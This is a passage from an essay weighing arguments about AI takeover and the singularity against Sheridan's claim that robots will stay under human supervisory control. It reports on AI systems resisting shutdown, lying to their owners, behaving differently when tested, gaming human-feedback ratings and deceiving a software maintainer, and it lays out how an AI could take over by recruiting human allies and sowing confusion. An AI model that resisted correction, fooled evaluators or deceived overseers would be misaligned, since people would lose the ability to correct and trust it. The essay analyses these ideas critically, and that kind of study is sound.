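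The deduction in the last row works perfectly against the one act it penalizes, but it does not stop a robot from locking the kitchen door or telling the person the coffee has already arrived. Designers could add deductions for these acts too, but they would then have to anticipate everything else a more intelligent machine might try.

Russell proposes making the machine unsure what people want. He and three colleagues set out the mathematics in a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot calculates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the average result is 2 points. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits and lets the owner decide, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the result is 10 points in the good case and 0 in the bad one, or 6 on average. The robot therefore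 does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is confident and the owner makes mistakes. If the plan has a 99% chance of being good and the owner decides wrongly 5% of the time, going ahead is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.4. The proposal shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but engineers would have to keep the machine uncertain even after it had learned a lot about people. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this in a large neural network.

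This reasoning concerns the best solution to a given problem. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing a goal into it, so whether the model pursues any goal consistently has to be tested by experiment. The toy example proves that resisting correction can be the best strategy even without a survival instinct, but it does not prove that training will produce machines that find and follow that strategy.

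Readers of the Human Progress newsletter disagreed about how to interpret such experiments. One pointed out that models which resist shutdown in one test comply in another when the wording changes, and concluded that this was closer to role-play than to a drive for self-preservation. Another agreed that today's models have no stable drive to preserve themselves but said they could be a problem without one. The second reader has a point, since people cannot reliably stop a machine that resists only under certain wordings if they do not know which ones. But such a machine would be much less dangerous than one that consistently planned to avoid shutdown.

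### LeCun's replies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known opponent of the idea that intelligent machines will try to escape control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the 2019 Scientific American article that prompted the debate with Russell, he and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence does not produce that drive by itself, any more than horns do. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent but live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador concluded that "even in the worst case, the robots will remain under our command", which is close to Sheridan's claim.

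*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who likewise holds that goals are separate from intelligence. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that superhuman robots would have no reason to depose anyone, while Bostrom infers that nobody can count on them to be friendly. The premise alone supports neither conclusion, because it leaves open which goals the machines will have.

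The evolutionary argument fails as a reply to Russell because it shows only that machines need not inherit a survival instinct, and Russell's coffee robot does not have one. The orangutan example does not help much either. An animal that lives alone gains little from dominating others, so Russell's account would not lead us to expect it to seek dominance.

LeCun made better points in the debate itself. He said that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand, but not of a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee. He also said that machines need power and are vulnerable to physical attack, and that even a virus, which has no intelligence, can kill a person. These vulnerabilities are reassuring in the case of a kitchen robot, but less so for software that can run as many copies in several data centres.

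LeCun also suggested building a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. He argued that it would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thought Russell was worried that armed defenders might also have the wrong goals. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems. Guard machines could well be useful, but people would need to control them too.

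LeCun's strongest reply is that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine with an open-ended goal, no safeguards and no way of adding new ones. He compared it to building a car without brakes. He also argued that controlling machines should be easier than controlling people or companies, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, whereas societies must rely on education and law. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks once the problems became clear.

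Russell took the Facebook example as proof of his own point, because a company with many clever engineers had given a powerful system the wrong objective. He and LeCun were both right. Facebook made the mistake, and it was able to correct it because the software had no way to resist. Russell fears a system that is capable enough to resist and has a reason to. LeCun's safeguards would have to work before a machine reached that stage, and engineers would have to find the objective they wanted to change, which is difficult in a neural network.

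LeCun has not changed his mind since. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reported that he blamed the year's incidents with AI agents on leaky "sandboxes", the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked. He may be right about the sandboxes, but Russell's coffee robot is meant to illustrate the same behavior, in which a machine does exactly what people ask by means they did not want.

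### Decisions that people cannot check

A machine with no reason to resist anyone could still escape human supervision if its decisions were too fast or too complicated for people to follow. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported that Hinton compared human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. Hinton added that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones.

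A machine can act too fast for a person to check everything it does, even when each decision is easy to understand. Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second and a person needs thirty seconds to check one. The person can check 120 of the 36,000 decisions made each hour, or one in 300. If a fault affects a thousand decisions, a random sample at this rate has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If a single decision does all the damage, the chance of catching it is one in 300. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to supervise a machine that makes frequent small mistakes, but not one that might make a rare and irreversible mistake.

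Complexity is a harder problem, because hiring more people to check a system does not help if none of them understands it. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) blames the design of neural networks, which spread what they have learned across a vast number of finely tuned values, with no separate parts that an engineer could inspect or replace. Erden concludes that such a system is inherently uncontrollable apart from its "statistical guarantees". Engineers can measure how often it behaves well in tests, but they can't tell why it does so or what it would do in untested conditions.

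Statistical guarantees are useful if the tests resemble real use, but less so if the machine can tell the two apart. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that AI systems can already detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

The first of two good answers to this worry is that checking is often easier than doing. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could never have found, and a simple program can check every step of a formal proof, however clever its author was. Checking works best where a correct answer has a precise definition. It is less helpful with a business plan or a proposed law, where the only conclusive test may be to try it.

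The second answer is that people choose how to build AI. Erden treats opacity as a limitation of the current method and looks to evolutionary biology for designs that engineers could understand at each level. If developers can build such systems, they can also decide how far to guide self-improvement by choosing which parts a machine may alter by itself and which changes need human approval.

Requiring human approval could greatly slow an explosion. In Chalmers's example of a speed explosion, infinitely many generations of machines fit into four years. If people spent one month reviewing each new design, the first 49 generations, enough for a hundredfold gain, would take about eight years. The pace could never exceed twelve generations a year, so progress would still be rapid but not runaway.

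This reply refutes the claim that self-improvement must escape human direction, but it is weaker as a prediction of what developers will do. Nobody has yet built a system on Erden's principles that can compete with large neural networks, which have become much more capable without becoming transparent. The monthly review also slows development, so a developer who skipped it would soon be far ahead.

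### Handing over control

People might also give up control voluntarily, because machines make better decisions and because rivals are letting machines decide. Suppose two companies each earn 10 while people approve their machines' decisions. If only one company drops human approval, it earns 15 and its rival earns 2. If both drop it, each earns 8. Each company therefore earns more by dropping approval, whatever the other does, even though both earn less than if they had both kept it.

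Vinge thought that nobody could stop this process, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Gibbs reported that Christiano described the same attitude among AI companies and warned of a "race to the bottom". In Christiano's view, one of the most likely ways to reach an extremely bad outcome is for the United States to decide that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. The United States would then have to continue anyway or stop while the adversary continued.

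Vinge's conclusion is too strong. If a regulator fined each company 7 for dropping human approval, both would do better to keep it. Governments impose costly safety rules on airlines and drug companies, and the companies have not avoided all of these rules by moving to countries with weaker ones. Airliners still carry pilots, although autopilots do most of the flying. But agreements between hostile countries are much harder to enforce than such rules, and AI could give those countries a much bigger advantage than autopilots do.

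Control can also pass to machines so gradually that nobody decides to hand it over. A company whose software plans all its deliveries may keep the right to switch the software off. After ten years without human planners, though, switching it off would mean stopping deliveries. People would technically still have the power to correct the software, but no practical way to use it. No machine would have resisted, and the company would have had a good commercial reason for each step.

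### Can people fully control advanced AI?

Yampolskiy, who defended the possibility of a singularity against Walsh, goes further than the writers above and argues that nobody will ever fully control a superintelligence. He begins *On Controllability of AI* (2020) by objecting that AI safety researchers have assumed a solution exists, whereas computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they spend years on it. He knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence in principle. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

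He then distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

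The passenger gets more help and has less say at each step down the list. Yampolskiy argues that no option on the list is satisfactory. A machine that obeys literally will carry out foolish and malicious orders, while one that acts on its own judgement leaves people at best safe but no longer in charge. He adds that a machine under explicit control can't comply with an order to disobey, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it.

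The puzzle shows only that no machine can obey every possible sentence. Soldiers can't either, yet they are under their officers' control. The trade-off between obedience and judgement is already familiar from everyday life. A taxi driver will stop when a passenger asks, but not in the fast lane, and few passengers would say that this puts the driver in control of them. A driver who understood passengers' interests far better than they did would be new, however.

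Yampolskiy also relies on known limits of computer science. A theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some specified thing. Engineers can still prove that particular programs are safe, especially ones designed with proof in mind, and Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. The theorem means that people cannot count on being able to check whatever superintelligence emerges, but it does not settle whether they could build one that they can check. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

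Yampolskiy concludes that people can achieve "Safer AI" but never AI that is 100% safe. This is almost certainly true, as it is of bridges and aircraft. He argues that partial safety is not good enough when the possible loss is human extinction. His argument has some force because small risks accumulate. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. But the total depends on whether the risk stays constant. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would always stay below 2%. We cannot tell which of these cases is more likely from an argument that the risk can never be zero.

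The argument therefore rules out a guarantee of human control, and it is fair to expect proof from anyone who offers one. The argument does not show that people will lose control of advanced AI, and it has little bearing on the machines Sheridan had in mind. Yampolskiy chose the hardest case, superintelligence, because he reasoned that a solution to it would also solve the easier ones. But a failure to control superintelligence would not mean that people cannot control a warehouse robot.

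### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, at the start of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He had led research at OpenAI on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen opposing the US military. He put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would lower the risk by slowing development.

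His reason concerns how companies train AI. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can earn high ratings by doing what its raters want or by learning to make its work look good to them. Where raters cannot tell the difference, training cannot favour the model that does what they want. As models become more capable, they get better at finding ways to score well without doing the job. Christiano gave a recent example in which an AI agent deceived the human maintainer of a software project who stood in its way.

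This is a better reason to expect trouble than the coffee robot. LeCun's point about foolish designers does not apply, because nobody has to write down a foolish goal. It also combines two of the problems above, because the models learn to game the grading where people cannot check the work. It is much less certain that gaming tests would lead to taking over a country. A model might learn a collection of tricks for particular tests without acquiring a general aim, and better grading might remove many of them.

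Christiano gave more detailed estimates in an interview a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. The two figures rest on slightly different assumptions, but together they imply that a superintelligence arriving that soon would have very roughly a 30% chance of taking over within the year. He thought that no current approach alone had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hoped that AI systems would help to find one that did. That hope is a version of Good's proviso and has the same weakness.

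These numbers are an expert's judgement, not the result of a calculation. Other experts reject both parts. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that LeCun told a meeting in Seoul in October that AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity. He also said that progress comes gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). LeCun's point about gradual progress is the more useful objection because, if he is right, people would see warning signs and have time to act on them. Christiano, however, thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He wants developers to stop training larger models now, while they work out how to slow down safely later.

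The kind of takeover he describes would not require robots. Gibbs reported his view that an AI system could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting aims against each other, and leave the public unsure whether to blame an emergency on the AI, a technology company or the government. Even if every robot had a human operator, some of those operators could be working for the AI, knowingly or not.

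## Sheridan's case that robots will stay under human control

In the Key Points of his 2016 review, Sheridan wrote that "essentially all robots" will be "controlled by humans" for the foreseeable future, as either teleoperators or telerobots. He was summarising a field rather than proving a claim, so readers have to gather his reasons from the rest of the review.

The abstract doesn't mention the singularity or superintelligence. It mentions artificial intelligence once, as something engineers build into robots that remain under human supervisory control. *Robots may be able to lift, drive, and chat* (2016), the press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, omits the sentence about human control, as the Kurzweil Library's report did, evidently because the society did not consider it newsworthy. The sentence is probably not a reply to Good or Kurzweil.

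Sheridan considered two kinds of specialised robot to be proven successes. People steer the first kind directly, in hazardous places and in medicine. The second kind consists of telerobots under supervisory control, used in space and in repetitive factory work. He thought that self-driving cars, social robots and humanoids for dangerous sites were at an early stage, and that nobody had yet shown general-purpose humanoids to be effective.

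A person was in charge of every kind of robot that Sheridan considered successful. This supports his case, but it partly reflects the subject of his review. A review of human-robot interaction will mostly cover robots that interact with people, and will leave out machines that run for years without anyone adjusting them.

### What a telerobot needs people for

Sheridan supports the claim mainly with a list of jobs that telerobots need people to do: planning, teaching, monitoring, repairing and learning. The list closely matches Sheridan and Hennessy's five steps of supervisory control.

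A system that Sheridan's laboratory built in the late 1970s shows how the operator and the computer divide the work. To teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then set the strength of the grip, turned the gripper half a turn, recorded that position too, and told the computer to pull. If the arm met more than a certain resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer opened the gripper, moved it back and turned the nut again. If the arm met less, the nut was free. After that, the operator only had to place the gripper on a new nut and start the program. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

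The computer closed the fast control loop here, but it had no model of what a nut was. If a nut had rusted in place, the program would have kept turning and pulling until somebody noticed. If the gripper had slipped off, the arm would have met no resistance, and the computer would have moved the empty gripper to the box as if it held the nut. A person watching would have recognised either problem at once.

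The jobs on the list depend on people for different reasons. People monitor and repair a robot because it fails, so a more reliable robot needs less of both. A robot that is better at learning also needs less teaching. But planning includes deciding what the robot is for. A robot that could plan a whole day's work on a farm would still need someone to tell it whether to grow wheat or barley, unless the owner had handed over that decision too.

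Sheridan and his colleagues wrote in the late 1970s that nobody knew how to build a completely autonomous undersea robot. They predicted that better computers would take over some human functions and put greater demands on the others. This prediction has held up well in aviation, where pilots now spend more of their time managing autopilots. But it doesn't explain why the trend would have to stop before computers took over every human function.

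### Context, speech and the last tenth

Sheridan also thought AI was weak at understanding context. He complained that the designers of self-driving cars had ignored the eye contact and hand signals drivers use with each other. A raised hand at a junction may mean "go ahead", "stop" or "hello" to a friend across the road, and people can usually tell which from the rest of the scene.

This was a fair point in 2016, but such weaknesses do not always last. In his undated essay on automation, Sheridan listed language translation and medical diagnosis among AI's unfulfilled promises. Machine translation has since become an everyday tool.

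A more durable argument is that the first 90% of replacing a person is much easier than the last 10%. Suppose a job has eight steps and a robot gets each one right nine times in ten. It will finish the job without help only 43% of the time. To finish 99 jobs in 100, it can fail at each step only about once in 800 attempts. Engineers who have reached 90% on each step therefore still have to cut the failure rate about eightyfold, and the remaining failures are the unusual ones they have had the least chance to study.

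Sheridan's argument explains why people stay involved for longer than enthusiasts expect, but it is a much weaker guide to how much they will do. In a hypothetical warehouse, robots carry out 10,000 jobs a day and a person spends six minutes on each one that goes wrong. At 90% reliability, the failures would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for a dozen people. At 99.9%, they would take one hour, and nobody would need to look at the robots for most of the day. Both cases are human control in Sheridan's sense, since he counted robots that people reprogram only intermittently and set no minimum for how often.

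Sheridan's remaining worry was that spoken commands can easily have unintended results. A joystick movement specifies how far and in which direction the machine should move, but a sentence leaves most of that out. Someone who tells a robot to "put the box on the table by the window" may not have noticed the glass already there, and hasn't made clear whether "by the window" describes the table or the spot on it. Russell's coffee robot has a more dangerous form of the same problem, but Sheridan had in mind machines that a person could stop and instruct again.

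### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Sheridan's main example was the final of a contest for disaster-response robots, held in California in June 2015. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had launched the contest after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, when the available robots could do little. Twenty-five teams qualified and 23 competed, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. The prizes totaled $3.5 million, according to Pellerin (2015) in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*.

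Each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks:

1. drive a small utility vehicle past some barriers;
2. get out of it;
3. open a door and go through;
4. turn a large valve;
5. cut a hole in a wall with a power tool;
6. do a surprise task, which was pulling a lever on one day and moving a plug on the other;
7. cross a patch of rubble or uneven blocks;
8. climb four steps.

The operators could not see the course, and the robots had no cables. During the driving, door and stairs tasks, the robots could send their operators about 300 million bits a second. During the other tasks, which simulated work inside a damaged building, DARPA cut off this link for up to 30 seconds at a time, with one-second bursts in between. The only constant connection carried 9,600 bits a second, and a one-megabyte photograph takes about 14 minutes to arrive at that speed. DARPA shortened the gaps as the hour went on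 and ended them after about 45 minutes, so that even teams relying on simple remote control could score something.

DARPA designed the restrictions to favour robots that could keep working on their own between instructions. Sheridan and Ferrell had studied the same problem of controlling a robot despite limited communication in the 1960s, though the limits they considered came from the distance to the Moon rather than a bad connection.

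Three robots completed all eight tasks, and 19 of the 23 teams scored at least one point. The winner, DRC-Hubo, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. In DARPA's informal trials, a non-athlete could do the whole course in about two minutes. Each team had only two official runs, and DARPA counted 26 falls across all of them, 14 on the first day and 12 on the second. One robot, Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP, got up again without help.

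No team's robot worked without its operators. CHIMP's better run is the best evidence for Sheridan. Pellerin reports that the team leader, Tony Stentz, described trouble throughout the course, including problems the team had never seen before. The operators supplied the last 10% by working out what was wrong each time and getting the robot through all eight tasks within the hour.

However, DARPA had asked for robots that people would supervise, and the teams built them, so the contest could not have shown much else. The contest is good evidence about the robots of 2015 but weak evidence about how long robots would keep needing operators.

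The DARPA Robotics Challenge also provides weaker support for human control than Sheridan's use of it suggests. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts of their mistakes. All of the top six teams had made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and his co-authors had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but the contest changed their minds, and they came to see the operators as the problem. They thought people were responsible for both the good performances and many of the failures.

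Trying to save time was a major cause of operators' mistakes, though the researchers found no robot that fell because it was moving too fast. Operators also had a lot to keep track of. They wanted to be able to set the speed of a single joint, choose where a foot should go or select a whole task, and switch quickly between these. Atkeson and colleagues suggested that the ideal control panel might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

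Their own robot provided an example of a better division of labour. While using the drill, it pushed so hard against the wall that it nearly tipped over. Software detected the problem and froze the robot, which gave the remote operator time to rebalance it. The operator alone would probably have reacted too late, and the software could not rebalance the robot on its own.

### Ten levels of automation

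Sheridan had thought about machines that needed no operator long before 2016. The ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Sheridan later explained in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they had wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

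Later writers have reworded the levels. GSAW (2020), a workshop for engineers who work on satellite ground systems, used a slightly different version from the one that robotics researchers usually give, which runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Choose one and carry it out |
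| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Choose one and carry it out |
| 4 | Suggests a single action | Follow the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Respond afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then tells the person only if asked | Ask, then respond |
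| 9 | Acts, then tells the person only if it decides to | Respond if told |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. Suppose an undersea vehicle finds a leaking valve while its operator is asleep. At level 5 the valve keeps leaking until the operator wakes and approves closing it, whereas at level 6 the computer closes it when the time for objections runs out. Level 6 is better if closing the valve is safe, but much worse if a diver's air supply runs through it. The veto is also useful only if the delay is long enough. If the operator needs thirty seconds to understand the situation and the computer waits ten, the system is effectively at level 7.

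Level 10 describes a machine that ignores people altogether. Sheridan had put it on his own scale 38 years before the review, so he considered full automation conceivable. His 2016 claim is a prediction that few robots would reach that level soon, not an argument that none could.

The scale also helps explain how a robot can be highly automated and still be under human control. Robotics researchers have pointed out that a single level for a whole machine is an average, and that the levels work better when applied to each part of a task. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A car's collision-warning system gathers and analyses information automatically but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver.

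The Perseverance rover's steering is close to level 10, but scientists on Earth decide which rocks are worth visiting. Sheridan's claim would be in doubt only if most robots reached level 10 for the whole job, including deciding what to do.

### Does more automation mean less control?

On this scale, human control can only go down as automation goes up, which is an obvious weakness. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made this his central criticism in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that designers had learned from the ten levels to treat automation and human control as a trade-off, and admitted that he had repeated the idea in his own textbook. He found the same assumption in the six levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles.

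Shneiderman replaced the single line with two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control. This gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Digital cameras, surgical robots |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

He thought that designers should usually aim for the top right. A surgical robot can let a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places, so the automation gives the surgeon more control over the operation.

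Some tasks are better left mostly to the machine or mostly to the person. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who enjoy playing the piano do not want a machine to play it for them. Shneiderman also warned against both too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots had no training in how to override it. Shneiderman praised some devices that limit human control, such as the interlock that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

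Shneiderman's criticism of Sheridan and Verplank's scale is right about whole tasks but not about single decisions. The scale describes a single decision well. If a computer decides when to inflate an airbag, the driver does not, and no design can give that decision to both. Shneiderman's diagram describes a whole task, such as taking a photograph. A photographer who lets the camera focus itself gives up one decision and gains time for others, such as when to press the shutter. Whether the photographer ends up with more control depends on which decisions matter.

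Shneiderman's claim that the levels implied full automation was the goal is weaker. Sheridan wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they were never meant as guidance for designers, and Shneiderman himself reports Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Still, a scale can mislead designers whatever its inventors intended. Shneiderman also quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board called the levels attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning research. He returned to the criticism in his 2022 chapter *Rising above the Levels of Automation*, where he rejected the assumption that more automation must mean less human control.

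If Shneiderman is right, rising automation alone is not evidence against Sheridan's claim. A person's presence is not enough to support the claim either, since both 737 MAX planes that crashed had two pilots at the controls.

### Others who expected people to stay

Several other researchers reached conclusions close to Sheridan's at about the same time, for different reasons. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, reviewed decades of research on automation in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She expected autonomy to arrive gradually, so people would have to oversee systems that could handle only part of a job for a long time. She also argued that the more reliable automation becomes, the less its overseers know about what is happening and the less able they are to take over. Her work supports Sheridan's prediction that people will remain necessary, but casts doubt on how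 well they will perform.

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who has worked with deep-sea robots, attacked the idea of full autonomy in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). He drew on fields where people had worked with remote and automatic machines for decades, including undersea exploration, aviation and spaceflight. He argued that better machines in these fields had more often changed where and when people did their work than removed them from it. The pilot of a military drone sits in a ground station, and a programmer makes choices that take effect months later on another planet. Mindell held that even a machine running alone is carrying out its designers' intentions.

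That is a useful correction to stories about machines that act entirely by themselves. But if the designers' past choices count as human control, people could almost never lose it. Even a level 10 machine that ignored everyone would count as under human control, because people built it. The idea also fits conventional programs better than neural networks, whose designers do not program their behaviour directly.

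*Partners of humans* (2017), by Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, is closest to Sheridan in scope, since its subtitle also refers to the "foreseeable future". Aleksander thought that robots' mental abilities would remain too different from people's for robots to take over, so he expected them to work as partners. Like Sheridan's remark about context, this argument depends on how good AI becomes, and it would be weaker if that difference disappeared.

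Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, offered an alternative to the singularity that he called "multiplicity", in which varied groups of people and machines solve problems together. One of his reasons is that in machine learning, a varied collection of simple decision-making programs often does better than any one of them because the programs make different mistakes.

The mathematics gives a stronger reason to combine different decision-makers than to include people among them. Suppose two machines are each right 99% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and they decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the group is right about 99.6% of the time, which is better than either machine alone. Replacing the person with a third machine raises the figure to 99.97%. The person becomes much more valuable if the machines tend to make the same mistakes, as they may if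 their makers trained them on similar data. But if the two machines are always wrong together, they will outvote the one person who could have corrected them. Multiplicity therefore works as a form of human control only if people have more power over the decision than a single vote among many.

Shneiderman argues that computers are tools, not teammates or collaborators, and that thinking of them this way makes it clearer who is responsible for what they do. He and Aleksander might design very similar robots, but they would differ on what should happen when a robot and its user disagree. A robot regarded as a partner may reasonably be given a say in the decision, while one regarded as a tool should do as it is told or stop.

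Shneiderman also quotes a rule named after Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, which gives a more practical reason to plan for human involvement. According to the rule, any deployed robot will be less autonomous than its designers intended and will lack good ways of working with the people who have to help it. Designers who expect a robot to work without people have little reason to build controls for them. The rule is a generalisation from experience and, like Sheridan's, could stop being true, but preparing for it takes little effort.

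### Sheridan after the review

Sheridan warned in the review that conclusions about this field may soon become invalid. Most of his reasons for thinking robots will stay under human control concern what robots could not yet do, so his claim needs checking again as robots improve.

In an interview a few months later, Sheridan focused more on how people and robots should divide the work than on whether people would keep control. Belfiore (2016) reports in *Driving While Blind* that Sheridan recommended sharing tasks because people with too little to do lose interest and react too late. His example was a cruise control that manages the car's speed while the driver steers. The roboticist Sanjiv Singh added that sharing gives engineers a long period to learn how a system fails before anyone depends on it completely. Sharing tasks is a sensible way to keep a driver involved, but it leaves part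 of the job to a person once a machine could do it, and owners may not want to pay for that.

Seven years later, Sheridan returned to the review in HFES's *Research to Practice* (2023), an August webinar where he was to go over its findings and suggest further research. The other speaker was Justin Croyle, a safety engineer at Amazon's robotics division. HFES credited his work with certified safety systems in more than 520,000 robots. One supervisor could not watch even a small fraction of that many robots, so most of the protection has to come from what engineers build into them beforehand.

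He also came to doubt that anyone could work out a general rule for dividing jobs between people and machines. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* covered a special journal issue on the subject, in which Sheridan commented that a science of dividing these jobs may be unachievable.

GSAW adapted a list of design rules from Sheridan's 2002 work. Each rule sounds reasonable but comes with an objection. For example, giving operators all the information they might want would overwhelm them. Finding the best combination of human and automatic control requires an explicit statement of what the system is for, which engineers often do not have. This objection may be a better reason to expect human control to continue than robots' clumsiness. Even a machine that is very good at its job could need people to tell it whether the result was what they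 wanted.

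## How the two positions have been judged and where they conflict

Hardly anyone has weighed the singularity thesis and Sheridan's claim against each other. Human factors researchers have mostly accepted his account of supervisory control but disagreed about how long it will remain accurate. Surveys about machines beyond human control have mostly not distinguished robots from other AI.

Elizabeth Broadbent, a health researcher at the University of Auckland, reviewed the psychology of human-robot interaction in *Interactions With Robots* (2016), a few months after Sheridan's review appeared. She asks in her introduction whether robots want to take over the world, but mentions neither the singularity nor Sheridan. She tells newcomers that almost all the robots in science fiction are fantasy, which was true in 2016 but does not predict what robots will be like in the future.

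Broadbent's definitions are more useful here. She calls a robot autonomous if it can perform tasks by itself "without continuous human guidance". Sheridan's telerobots meet that definition because people instruct them only now and then. The Perseverance rover is therefore autonomous in Broadbent's terms and under human control in Sheridan's, and the two can still agree about everything the rover does.

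Watching a robot does not always reveal whether a person is controlling it, either. Some guide robots in shopping malls and museums normally run by themselves, but Broadbent reports that researchers often operate them remotely during experiments. A shopper asking for directions may be unable to tell the difference.

### Hancock's call for limits

Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, was more worried about where automation was heading. His definitions of automation and autonomy appear in *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 conference paper by Brill, Bliss and colleagues. Automation follows largely fixed steps towards one of a few outcomes its designers foresaw. A washing machine is an example. An autonomous system learns from experience and permanently changes what it can do, so its actions become harder to predict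 over time. For instance, a delivery robot that kept revising its own driving might, after a year, behave quite differently from the robot engineers had tested.

Hancock expected some automation to develop into autonomy. He wanted designers to set limits immediately because he thought such systems would change far faster than people evolve. He repeated this call in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017) and asked practitioners to put users' needs before technical and financial goals. He was not optimistic that society would respond.

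An obvious limit would be to stop a system from learning once people start using it, so that they get the version engineers tested. This makes the system easier to check but may make it perform worse. A hospital system that kept learning, for example, might save patients who would die if it had been frozen.

Hancock's comparison with evolution is misleading, since people do not have to evolve to supervise a machine. They can build better instruments, hire more supervisors or change the law, which takes years rather than millennia. His definition of autonomy also covers machines that are hard to predict, whether or not they are dangerous. A spam filter that learns from every email would count as autonomous, while a guided missile with fixed software would not. But his argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because people could lose control of ordinary machines that keep changing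 after their designers have finished work on them.

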